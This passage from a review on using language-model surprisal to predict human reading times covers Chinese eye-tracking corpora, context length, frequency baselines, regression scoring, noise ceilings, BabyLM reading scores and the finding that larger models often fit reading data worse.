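| Several words, one token | 15.0% | 13.3% | 6.6% |
| Boundaries cross | 6.7% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The surprisal of a span is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. If the span is a single corpus word, its reading times stay as they are. If it contains several words, their reading times have to be merged, and this doesn't work for every measure.

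Suppose a reader looks once at 这些, for 200 milliseconds, and then once at 人才, for 220. The total reading time of the span is 420 milliseconds, even if the reader looked elsewhere in between. The first fixation duration is 200 milliseconds, but working this out requires a record of which word the reader fixated first. GECO-CN and HKP include that record, but MECO doesn't, so Zhu and colleagues left its multi-word spans out of the analysis of first fixation duration.

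The gaze duration of a span can't be recovered from the gaze durations of its words. Here the gaze durations of 这些 and 人才 are 200 and 220 milliseconds. If the eye went straight from 这些 to 人才, the gaze duration of the span is 420 milliseconds. If it jumped back to earlier text first, the gaze duration of the span is only 200, because the eye left the span before reaching 人才.

Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the gaze durations of all multi-word spans, which make up 21.7% of the spans in GECO-CN, 14.1% in HKP and 10.0% in MECO. The dropped spans are probably not a random sample, since tokenizers tend to store frequent strings as single tokens. Gaze duration and total reading time also now come from different sets of words, with 253,298 observations for gaze duration and 348,105 for total reading time in GECO-CN.

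With this procedure, surprisal improved the predictions for all three measures in all three corpora, but larger models did better only in some corpora. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues attributed this mainly to small samples and to models trained mostly on other languages.

### How much context to give the model

A word's surprisal also depends on how much of the preceding text the model receives. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens, so researchers working with a novel have to shorten the context. Some researchers shorten it deliberately to imitate the limits of human memory.

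*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 with 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens, on four English datasets. Two datasets recorded eye movements, and in the other two people revealed the text word by word or chose each next word. In most of the data, the fit was good with about 2 to 4 tokens of context, got worse as the context grew towards 20, and then improved again. It was best overall at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. A study that compares only short contexts could therefore conclude that less context is better. Kuribayashi and colleagues found in 2022 that limiting the context to the current sentence can improve the fit.

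Provo is of little use for this question because its passages average only 60 tokens. The benefit of distant context is clear in the three datasets with longer texts.

Part of the benefit of long contexts comes from keeping track of who and what the text is about. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl", a reader knows that the girl is Sue. Kajikawa and colleagues replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns in the text they gave the model, but kept the reading times from people who had read the original. This removed about 20 to 40% of the benefit.

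Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, tested the effect of context length using the multilingual model mGPT and data from 45 Chilean readers of the Spanish texts in MECO. The average surprisal of a word was 4.64 bits with the full passage as context and 7.48 bits with only the last three words. The standardized effect of surprisal on total reading time nearly halved, from 0.087 with the full passage to 0.073 with the last 20 words, 0.062 with 10, 0.057 with 5 and 0.050 with 3. The effect did not dip at medium lengths, perhaps because Portillo López looked only at total reading time, and the dip Kajikawa and colleagues found was strongest in early measures such as first fixation duration.

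The first version of the Spanish study contained a tokenization error. Correcting it and several smaller mistakes changed some of the estimates and one conclusion.

### Word frequency from the same model

Common words are easier to read than rare ones, and they tend to be more predictable. To separate the two effects, researchers add word frequency to the regression model, usually as unigram surprisal, which is a word's surprisal without context. Michaelov and Levy note that unigram surprisal often helps predict reading times even when the regression already includes a language model's surprisal. A poor frequency estimate can therefore make context look more or less important than it is.

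Most studies take frequencies from a word list such as wordfreq, a free software package, and surprisal from a language model. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, argue that both should come from the same model. Their example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by either "salt" or "coriander":

| | salt | coriander |
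|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in context (mGPT) | 2.96 bits | 8.58 bits |
| Unigram surprisal, wordfreq | 14.62 bits | 20.10 bits |
| Unigram surprisal, mGPT | 19.63 bits | 31.52 bits |
| Help from context, using wordfreq | 11.66 bits | 11.52 bits |
| Help from context, using mGPT | 16.67 bits | 22.94 bits |

The help from context is a word's unigram surprisal minus its surprisal in context. With wordfreq's frequencies, the soup context helps about equally with both words, but with mGPT's own frequencies it helps much more with "coriander". Unigram surprisal is higher under mGPT than under wordfreq by 5 bits for "salt" and by more than 11 for "coriander". The regression model would absorb this difference if it were the same for every word.

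A language model doesn't contain a list of word frequencies, so Hopton and colleagues have to estimate them from text the model generates. For each word, they take the probability the model gives it at every position in the text, whether or not it actually comes next, and average these probabilities. Simply counting the words in the text can miss rare ones. Even ten million samples from mGPT contained fewer than half of the different Finnish words in MECO. In their English test, averaging probabilities reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 10 to 13 compared with counting.

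They then repeated an earlier analysis of gaze durations in 11 languages with the new frequencies. The help from context predicted reading times significantly better than before, but word frequency still predicted gaze duration better than surprisal in context did.

Using the same model for both numbers makes them consistent, but not necessarily right for the reader. mGPT's text leans towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which makes it a poor basis for estimating how common an English word is. Hopton and colleagues developed a version of their method that samples more from the language in question. They also accept that the most accurate frequencies may not match people's own sense of how common words are. For instance, word counts from film subtitles seem to match people's reactions to words better than counts from edited publications do.

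## Scoring the match between surprisal and reading times

Researchers score a language model by measuring how much its surprisals improve the prediction of reading times beyond what each word's length and frequency already predict. They account for length and frequency because long, rare words tend to have high surprisal and also take longer to read. Even the surprisals of a model that used only word frequency would correlate reasonably well with reading times.

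### Two regression models

To find out, they fit two regression models to the same reading times. The baseline model leaves surprisal out and the full model includes it:

baseline: time = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · log frequency + b₃ · position + spillover terms + reader + error

full: time = everything in the baseline + c₀ · surprisal of the word + c₁ · surprisal of the previous word + …

Position is the word's place in the sentence or on the line, and some studies omit it. The spillover terms are the properties of the preceding words. In *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, for example, de Varda and Marelli (2023) included the length, frequency and surprisal of the current word and the two before it. They also let length and frequency interact, so that the effect of frequency could be larger for long words than for short ones.

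Fitting a regression model means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded times as probable as possible. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and the difference between the two models is the language model's predictive power:

predictive power = log-likelihood(full) − log-likelihood(baseline)

### An invented example

As an example, we can use the gaze durations from the hiker sentence and two language models, A and B. We assume that in both full models, each bit of surprisal above an average of 5 adds 5 milliseconds to the baseline prediction.

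| | hiker | found | dog | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze duration (ms) | 210 | 230 | 250 | 240 |
| Baseline prediction (ms) | 230 | 220 | 210 | 200 |
| Surprisal from A (bits) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Prediction with A (ms) | 225 | 220 | 215 | 220 |
| Surprisal from B (bits) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Prediction with B (ms) | 230 | 225 | 220 | 205 |

The regression assumes that recorded times scatter around the prediction in a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that curve is 40 milliseconds, the log-likelihood of a word is −4.61 − error²/3,200. The log-likelihoods of the four words add up to −19.59 for the baseline, −19.04 with A and −19.23 with B. The predictive power is therefore 0.55 for A and 0.36 for B.

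A does better overall because of "was", the word that rules out the initial interpretation of the sentence. On the other three words together, B does slightly better. A real analysis would use thousands of words and estimate the coefficients and the standard deviation separately for each regression model.

The score depends on the pattern of the surprisals, not on their overall scale. If a third model gave every word twice the surprisal that A does, the regression would halve the coefficient, and the two models would have the same predictive power.

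### Repeated readers, repeated words and held-out data

Portillo López analysed 46,442 reading times from the Spanish part of MECO, but they came from only 45 readers and 888 different words. Because times from the same reader or on the same word resemble one another, a regression that treated all 46,442 as independent would make the evidence for surprisal look much stronger than it is.

Random effects deal with this. The separate baseline for each reader, mentioned earlier, is called a random intercept, and the regression pulls it towards the group average when there is little data on that person. A random intercept for words does the same for whatever makes a particular word slow apart from its length and frequency. Portillo López used both:

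log(duration) ~ surprisal + frequency + length + (1 | participant) + (1 | word)

Researchers may also include random slopes, which let readers differ in how strongly a property of the text affects them. Zhu and colleagues gave each reader a slope for word length. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026), which tests models that process text as images, gives each reader a slope for the language model's predictor. Its baseline lacks that slope, so the score also includes the benefit of letting readers differ. Scores from the two studies would not be comparable even on the same data.

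Another problem is that adding a predictor can never lower the log-likelihood on the data used for fitting. Even a column of random numbers raises it, by about half a nat per coefficient on average. The usual remedy is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers split the data into ten parts, fit both regression models on nine, compute the log-likelihoods on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. A useless predictor tends to lower the log-likelihood on held-out data. Hopton and colleagues used this method, and in the pixel study its results agreed with those of the main analysis.

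Holding data out changes little for simple regressions on large corpora. De Varda and Marelli had about 65,000 observations per language and three extra coefficients, so useless predictors would have raised the log-likelihood by only about 1.5 nats. Holding data out matters more for small corpora and for regressions that fit flexible curves. Holding out whole texts is a stricter test than removing single observations at random, which leaves other people's times on the same words in the same places in the data used for fitting.

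### How much of the effect belongs to frequency

Surprisal in context and word frequency overlap so much that the baseline largely decides how important surprisal looks. The help from context, introduced in the previous section, links the two:

surprisal in context = unigram surprisal − help from context

A linear regression with unigram surprisal and surprisal in context therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one with unigram surprisal and the help from context. But on its own, surprisal in context predicts reading times partly because it contains unigram surprisal, which is removed from the help from context.

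Hopton and colleagues repeated an 11-language analysis from Opedal and colleagues (2024) in which the baseline contained only random effects for readers and trials. Surprisal's score therefore included all the predictive power it shares with frequency, but was still lower than frequency's score.

Context may still have an effect. Portillo López ran the Spanish analysis with two frequency lists, one based on subtitles. With both lists, surprisal predicted reading times beyond the effects of frequency and length. The lists correlate at 0.95, so repeating the analysis with the second is a limited check.

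The opposite finding is a bigger problem for surprisal theory. In *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (2024), Shain found that readers get through common words faster regardless of how well they fit the context. If reading times depended only on a word's probability in context, frequency would add nothing once surprisal is in the regression. Shain took frequencies from a corpus chosen to resemble GPT-2's training data, so a mismatch between the two sources is a less likely explanation. Common words may be quicker to recognise, or readers' expectations may depend more on frequency, and less on context, than the language model's do. Opedal and colleagues argue along the lines of the second explanation that medium-sized models balance frequency and context more as readers do.

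A change of baseline can also reverse the ranking of two language models. Suppose a researcher has average reading times for 1,000 words, and unigram surprisal correlates with them at 0.40. Language model C mostly tracks frequency, while D draws more on context:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reading time | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with unigram surprisal | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Predictive power, frequency not in the baseline | 97 | 65 |
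| Predictive power, frequency in the baseline | 11 | 18 |

C wins easily if the baseline leaves out frequency, and loses if the baseline includes it. With a poor frequency list, the result would fall in between, because C would get credit for whatever the list missed. The choice of frequency list can therefore affect which language model appears more human-like.

### A straight line or a curve

The full model above assumes that each additional bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time. In OneStop, each bit added 6.7 milliseconds to total reading time. The model therefore predicts that a word with probability 1/4 takes 6.7 milliseconds longer to read than one with probability 1/2, and that a word with probability 1/2,048 also takes 6.7 milliseconds longer than one with probability 1/1,024.

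Reading time might instead be linear in the probability itself. If the drop from 1/2 to 1/4 still added 6.7 milliseconds, the drop from 1/1,024 to 1/2,048 would add only about a hundredth of a millisecond, so all improbable words would be about equally hard. Or reading time might rise more and more steeply with surprisal, so that each halving of the probability adds more time than the one before.

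The shape of the relation between surprisal and reading time affects how a writer should spread information over a sentence. If the relation is linear, one word of 4 bits adds as much reading time as two words of 2 bits each. If reading time grew with the square of surprisal, the single word would add 16 units and the two words 8 together, so spreading the information evenly would make the sentence faster to read.

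To test the shape of the relationship, researchers replace the single coefficient with a flexible curve and check whether it bends. Smith and Levy concluded in 2013 that reading time is roughly linear in surprisal. Part of their evidence came from a self-paced reading dataset, in which people pressed a button to reveal each word. That dataset, which Kajikawa and colleagues reused, has 35 readers and 13 passages totaling 7,234 words. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion using much more data, including the 408,439 fixations from Dundee. An effect that is logarithmic in predictability is linear in surprisal, because surprisal is already a logarithm.

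In 2023, Wilcox, Pimentel, Meister, Cotterell and Levy tested the shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time in 11 languages. The flexible curves were nearly straight. That is good evidence against a dependence on probability itself, which would produce a curve that flattens within a few bits. It is weaker evidence against a curve that steepens only for very surprising words, because ordinary text contains few of them.

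Brothers and Kuperberg argued in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (2020) that the effects are linear in probability. De Varda and Marelli cite the paper as a dissenting view but consider the evidence for a linear effect of surprisal strong enough to model it that way.

### The effect across languages

Most of the early evidence came from English and other Germanic languages. Wilcox and colleagues used mGPT to compute surprisal for the MECO texts in 11 languages from five families, and found that surprisal helped predict reading times across these languages. They also fitted separate regression models with the surprisal of the current word, the previous word and the one before that. The effect was mainly on the current word, with little spillover.

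De Varda and Marelli tested ten languages from four families with XGLM, a family of multilingual models in four sizes. They fitted 120 regression models, one for each combination of language, model size and reading measure. Surprisal significantly predicted gaze duration and total reading time in every case, and first fixation duration in the vast majority. The effect of model size on the fit depended on the reading measure, as described in the next section.

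The two studies agree, but they are not independent, because both used MECO and they share nine languages. Each language has only 12 encyclopedic texts, so the results are weak evidence about fiction or conversation. The Chinese results of Zhu and colleagues add evidence from other genres, since two of their three corpora are a novel and news reports. Surprisal helped predict reading times in all three corpora, but only weakly. In the news corpus, its raw correlation with reading time was at most 0.04 for first fixation duration, 0.09 for gaze duration and 0.23 for total reading time. Effects this small are easy to miss, and the two earlier Chinese studies missed them.

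### Why raw gains can't be compared across corpora

The log-likelihood is a sum over observations, so a larger corpus gives a larger gain even if surprisal helps no more with each word. The gains that Zhu and colleagues report for total reading time show how misleading this can be. These are for their model with 160 million parameters:

| Corpus | Observations | Gain | Gain per 1,000 observations |
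|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (novel) | 348,105 | 2,506 | 7.2 |
| HKP (news) | 195,840 | 508 | 2.6 |
| MECO (encyclopedic) | 27,192 | 100 | 3.7 |

HKP's total gain is five times MECO's, but MECO's gain per observation is larger. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare gains only within a corpus. De Varda and Marelli standardised their gains within each language.

Dividing by the number of observations doesn't remove the effect of noise. If the standard deviation in the hiker example were 100 milliseconds instead of 40, which is closer to the variation in real single fixations, the predictive power of A would fall from 0.55 to 0.09, even with the same predictions and recorded times. The predictive power of B would fall in the same proportion, so the ranking within the corpus wouldn't change.

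A noise ceiling puts a score in proportion by estimating how well any model of the text could do. Suppose that words truly differ in reading time with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and that single readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 100. A perfect model could then explain this share of the variance:

40² / (40² + 100² / number of readers averaged)

The most variance a model could explain is 14% for single readings, 62% for averages over 10 readers and 93% for averages over 84. A language model that explains 10% has therefore done very well if it was scored on single readings, but poorly if it was scored on averages over 84 readers.

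Nobody knows the true values, but researchers can estimate the ceiling from how well readers predict one another. They randomly split the readers into two groups, average the times within each group and correlate the averages. Because each group has only half the readers, this correlation r is too low for the whole sample, and the standard correction replaces it with 2r/(1 + r). With 10 readers, two groups of five would correlate at about 0.44, and the correction raises this to 0.62, which matches the formula.

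The ceiling covers everything about the text that affects reading, including word length and frequency, so surprisal can add at most the ceiling minus what the baseline already explains. The ceiling applies only to models without information about the individual reader. A model with access to a reader's earlier fixations could exceed it.

Noise may explain some differences between methods of measuring reading. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) used language models to predict the reading times of whole sentences. For the eye movements in OneStop, the predictions explained about 60% of the variance even for words far into a sentence. For self-paced reading, the figure dropped to nearly zero after about the 25th word, and the paper suggests that the noise ceiling may limit how well models can predict these times. But for noise to explain the drop, the self-paced times would have to get noisier as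 the sentence goes on.

### The BabyLM reading score

The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, includes a standing test of this kind. Participants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track, to see how much they can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the organisers added reading times that year, and describe the score as a correlation between surprisal and the time people took to read each word or spent looking at it.

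A plain correlation would reward a model for tracking word frequency. The 2026 scoring program controls for length, frequency and other factors, according to Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. If the baseline explains a share R₀² of the variance in reading times and adding surprisal raises this to R₁², the score is:

q = (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

If explained variance rises from 20% to 24%, q is 0.04/0.80 = 0.05, which the leaderboard shows as 5. For an ordinary linear regression, q can be converted to predictive power, since the gain in log-likelihood per observation is −½ ln(1 − q).

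Yang and colleagues list the scores of ten entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. Two are their own, from a project that an AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out autonomously. The other eight have the highest overall scores among other participants' entries. The right-hand column averages seven tests of grammar, knowledge and other language abilities.

| Entry | Reading | Language tasks |
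|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, Principle-guided | 8.20 | 53.15 |
| Qiushi Engine, Frontier | 8.17 | 52.86 |
| BabySteps | 7.67 | 53.59 |
| RecGPT-10M | 6.92 | 52.40 |
| instanton-hybrid | 6.35 | 51.53 |
| compagg relay | 5.84 | 51.81 |
| compagg relay (s0) | 5.84 | 51.79 |
| synonly (s0) | 5.82 | 51.46 |
| WWM curriculum | 5.42 | 52.97 |
| Wordpiece-24-4 | 1.84 | 52.85 |

The entries score within about two points of one another on the language tasks, but their reading scores differ by more than a factor of four. Wordpiece-24-4 has by far the lowest reading score, yet it almost matches Frontier on the language tasks. The difference between the top two reading scores means little, because Yang and colleagues got 8.22 and 8.20 when they continued training Frontier twice with identical settings except for the random seed.

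No model can score 100. If the noise ceiling were 62% and the baseline explained 20%, a perfect model would score about 52. Without a noise ceiling for the BabyLM data, we can't tell how close a score of 8.20 is to the best possible result. The data also cover only 205 English sentences.

Participants have little reason to concentrate on reading times, since the reading score is one of nine equally weighted parts of the overall score. Raising Wordpiece-24-4's reading score from 1.84 to 8.20 would add only 0.7 points to its overall score. The separate human-likeness rating is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts reading times. In 2025, the winner in the smaller track won largely because of its result on a test of whether models learn words in the same order as children.

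Better language skills don't guarantee that a model will match people better on human-likeness tests, which include reading times. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, trained models that learn how to split words into tokens instead of using a fixed tokenizer. In the 100-million-word track, the better of the two models beat the GPT-2 baseline by 3.16 points on tests of grammar, knowledge and reasoning. Models with fixed tokenizers did better on the human-likeness tests, though none did well.

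## Whether better language models predict reading better

Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal in bits. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that averages 6 bits per word has a perplexity of 64, which is equivalent to choosing among 64 equally likely words each time. Results in 2018 suggested that models with lower perplexity also predicted reading times better. Since then, studies of large transformers in English have mostly found that models with lower perplexity predict reading times worse. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling and have proposed several explanations for it.

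### How the answer changed

Goodkind and Bicknell trained their seven models on about 0.8 billion words of news and scored them on 289,726 gaze durations from Dundee:

| Model | Perplexity | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word counts | 291 | 151 |
| Three-word counts | 191 | 218 |
| Four-word counts | 172 | 224 |
| Five-word counts | 169 | 228 |
| Recurrent network | 113 | 231 |
| Network and five-word counts, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
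| Network and five-word counts, best weights | 73 | 284 |

The recurrent network fits the trend poorly. Its perplexity was a third lower than that of the five-word counts, but its predictive power was only 3 points higher. Combining the network with the counts added about 50 points. The network was an early sign that a model can improve at predicting text without improving much at predicting reading, though Goodkind and Bicknell treated it as an exception.

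With larger models, the trend reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 transformers from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used the models to predict go-past times from Dundee and self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, a collection of ten stories read by 181 people. In every family and on both datasets, predictive power fell with each increase in model size. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* later compared 30 public models on OneStop and found that one of the smallest, Pythia-70M, had the highest predictive power.

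Large transformers do not necessarily predict reading times worse than the older models, though. Oh and Schuler also tested the neural models from the 2020 study that had confirmed the original trend, and those models generally did worse than their own transformers. Predictive power therefore seemed to rise with model quality up to a point and then fall.

Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for that point in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, using eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained all eight on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps, and had saved copies along the way. Most of the models predicted reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. At that stage, size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after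 300 billion tokens, each model fit reading times worse than the next smaller one.

The peak at two billion tokens is approximate. The nearest saved copies on either side are from training steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could be anywhere from about one to four billion tokens. The baseline also left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

They then trained eight smaller models for 10,000 steps. Fit improved with size up to a tiny model with two layers, and declined beyond it. When they plotted predictive power against perplexity, models of different sizes lay on one continuous curve that rose and then fell. This suggests that size matters mainly because larger models get further along the curve. The curve also reconciles the two sets of results, since Goodkind and Bicknell's models were trained on less than a billion words and were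 probably still on the rising part.

### Rare words and names

Oh and Schuler (2022) also examined which words' reading times the larger models predicted poorly, and names were among the worst. People take longer to read a name such as "Elvis Presley" than a common noun such as "singer", apparently because a name brings more associations to mind. But for a language model, "Presley" is almost certain after "Elvis", so its surprisal is very low. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below that of the smallest.

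The errors spread to other words through the regression model. Suppose that readers slow down by 24 milliseconds on "Presley" and by 9 on "will". A small language model assigns the two words surprisals of 8 and 3 bits, so a coefficient of 3 milliseconds per bit predicts both slowdowns correctly. A large model assigns them 4 and 3 bits. If the regression has no other terms, the best coefficient is now 4.9, which predicts 20 milliseconds for "Presley" and 15 for "will". The first prediction is too low and the second too high, even though both models gave "will" the same surprisal. In the real data, too, the reading times predicted from larger models were too short for names and too long for some function words.

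Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) proposed that word frequency explains why larger models, and models trained on more data, predict reading times less well. They tested 25 models on the Natural Stories, Dundee, GECO and Provo corpora, and divided the words in each corpus into five groups by frequency. In all four corpora, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the rarest group, even when the regression included frequency.

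Checkpoints saved during the training of the Pythia models show that models of all sizes learned frequent words first and gave similar surprisals early on. Learning rarer words then improved the fit to reading times until about training step 1,000. From step 2,000 on, the larger models kept improving on rare words while the smaller ones slowed down, and the larger models' errors in predicting reading times grew faster.

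Oh and colleagues also tested whether larger models predict rare words well because they use more distant context. When the researchers cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal rose more for the larger models than for the smaller ones, so the larger models had relied more on distant text. But even with nine tokens, the larger models predicted the rare words better, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

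A curved relation between surprisal and reading time is unlikely to explain the results. Oh and colleagues used the logarithm of reading times, in effect assuming that each extra bit of surprisal adds more time than the last. That assumption usually improves the fit of larger models, but they still fit reading times worse than smaller ones.

This is good evidence about where the larger models go wrong, but it doesn't settle whether Shain's frequency effect arises because readers expect rare words less than the models do or just take longer to recognise them. Oh and colleagues consider both kinds of explanation possible.

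### Texts the models had already read

Many of the texts in reading corpora are available online, so language models may have been trained on them. A large model that had memorised these texts would give their words very low surprisal, and inverse scaling on them would be weak evidence of how the model predicts new text.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training collections for the longest exact match with each passage in five reading corpora. The collections were the Pile, the 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Some Provo passages appeared in full, mostly fewer than ten times. In the other four corpora, the longest matches were short compared with the passages.

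Oh and colleagues trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the reading passages. The larger models still fit the reading data worse on all five corpora. When the models were also trained on the passages, the largest lost the most predictive power. Leakage of the passages into training data can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling can occur without it.

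Although the search could not detect paraphrases and the new models were small, the second experiment makes leakage an unlikely cause of the basic effect. Researchers who test newer models still have to check for leakage, because the texts have been online longer and training collections have grown.

### A sudden change during training

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suggest that the two-billion-token peak is a coincidence. They propose that the fit to reading times starts to decline at a phase transition fairly early in training, when some of a transformer's many attention heads quickly become specialised. Each head computes its own set of weights on the earlier words. Induction heads learn to copy, so if "Presley" followed "Elvis" earlier in the text, they help the model predict "Presley" the next time "Elvis" appears. Other heads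 begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.

The Pythia models all train in the same way, so their transitions come at about the same time. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained small GPT-2-style models and varied how much text each model processed per training step, which moved the transition. In some models it came after only about 64 million tokens. The peak in predictive power moved with the transition, over a range of three orders of magnitude, in Dundee, Provo and Natural Stories, but not in MECO.

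The evidence that the transition causes the decline is weaker. If the specialised heads were responsible, switching them off should improve the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time in five models, but found no relationship that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They also trained models with a penalty for forming specialised heads. Penalising the grammatical heads tended to produce a better final fit than normal training, though the fit of many models still declined somewhat. Penalising copying had mixed effects. These models had only two layers, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

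### Short word sequences and the timing of the eyes

If reading times mostly follow short-range word statistics, as Michaelov and Levy argue, language models should fit reading times best when their probabilities are closest to those statistics. Transformers learn the frequencies of single words first, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. As they learn more complex relations later in training, their surprisals move away from the simple statistics.

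If this is right, plain word counts should not show inverse scaling. Michaelov and Levy counted sequences of one to five words in six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and correlated the resulting surprisals with average reading times in Provo. Single words and word pairs gave higher correlations than any longer sequence, and using a larger collection slightly improved them.

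Michaelov and Levy then followed ten Pythia models through training. At each saved stage, they measured how strongly a model's surprisal correlated with reading times and with surprisal computed from short word sequences. The two correlations rose and fell together. They repeated the analysis with GECO and two more model families. When they used gaze duration and word pairs, the two correlations had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other in every family and both corpora. For first fixation duration, the match was usually closer with three-word sequences.

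They expect this because of the timing of eye movements. Suppose a reader looks at "the" and then at "dog" for 250 milliseconds each. The saccade between them takes up to 40 milliseconds, and, as explained earlier, the reader must start programming the next saccade within 140 milliseconds of landing on "dog". By then, about 250 + 40 + 140 = 430 milliseconds have passed since the reader first looked at "the" (Michaelov and Levy give a maximum of 450).

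Brain recordings suggest that a reader would have to decide when to leave "dog" before fully integrating "the" with the preceding text. The N400, a brain response roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, seems to reflect the activation of the word's meaning, and responses associated with fitting the word into the sentence come later. An expectation based on short word sequences, however, requires recognising only the last word or two.

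The sum in the timing argument leaves out the time readers gain by previewing each word before they look at it. The argument also concerns only the most recent words, because readers have had plenty of time to interpret the beginning of the sentence. Michaelov and Levy accept that the beginning may influence readers' expectations. The argument doesn't directly apply to the later fixations included in go-past time and total reading time, although most words in Provo and GECO get only one fixation.

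The evidence has two further problems. Michaelov and Levy used plain correlations, which are higher for a model whose predictions stay close to word frequency. Saved stages of the same model are also not independent, so two quantities that both rise early and fall later will correlate strongly whatever the reason. The results on context length are mixed too. Kuribayashi (2022) found that shorter contexts could help, as this account predicts, but Kajikawa and colleagues found that GPT-2 fit best with hundreds of tokens of context.

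### Chinese readers and three different answers

Zhu and colleagues tested both inverse scaling and the short-sequence account on their three Chinese corpora. They trained five models with Pythia's design on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and saved each model 40 times. Their regressions included word length and frequency. The table shows average predictive power late in training. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

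| Corpus and measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, first fixation duration | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| GECO-CN, gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN, total reading time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, first fixation duration | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| HKP, gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
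| HKP, total reading time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, first fixation duration | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| MECO, gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO, total reading time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

In GECO-CN, the detective novel, larger models predicted every measure better, although the gains shrank among the largest models. In HKP, the news reports, the two largest models predicted first fixation and gaze durations worst, while the middle-sized model predicted total reading time best. In MECO, the encyclopedic texts, the three smallest models predicted total reading time about equally well, and the two largest did much worse.

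The point in training when models best predicted reading times also depended on the corpus. The largest model predicted total reading time in MECO best after about 0.17 billion training tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for HKP and 13.5 billion for GECO-CN. This is hard to explain by a phase transition in the model alone, because the transition happens at the same point in training whichever corpus researchers later test the model on.

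The short-sequence account did well on HKP and MECO, where predictive power fell after its peak as the models' surprisals moved away from three-word statistics. It didn't fit GECO-CN. The largest model's correlation with those statistics dropped by 0.19 in both GECO-CN and HKP, but the model lost only 1 to 3% of the peak predictive power in GECO-CN, compared with 24 to 41% in HKP. The test was less fair for GECO-CN, because Zhu and colleagues took their word-sequence statistics from Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for the novel used in that corpus.

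Genre doesn't explain the difference. GECO-CN is the only story among the three, but the English GECO is also a detective novel, and larger models did worse on it. Skimming doesn't explain the difference either. People read the MECO texts most slowly, and skimming would weaken the effect of surprisal for models of all sizes rather than reverse their order.

The effect of model size also depends on the reading measure. De Varda and Marelli found that, across the ten languages they studied, larger models predicted early measures worse and late measures better. The pattern is similar in HKP, where predictive power falls by 42% from the smallest model to the largest for first fixation duration but rises slightly for total reading time. In MECO, predictive power falls for all three measures.

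So there is no general rule that better language models predict reading better, or that they predict it worse. In all three Chinese corpora, as in English, fit rises early on, but what happens after that depends on the text and the measure. A claim that larger models are less human-like readers needs to specify the text and the measure. MECO's sharp decline is based on only 12 short texts, so it should carry less weight than the pattern in a whole novel.

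The answer also depends on which part of the model researchers use. Surprisal computed from a large model's inner layers can recover some of the fit that is lost as models grow, and larger models' attention weights match readers' regressive saccades better than smaller models' do. But when Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) used whole internal states to predict reading times and brain scans in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, they found that larger models predicted both worse, after controlling for the larger number of predictors these models supply.

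### Instruction tuning and prompts

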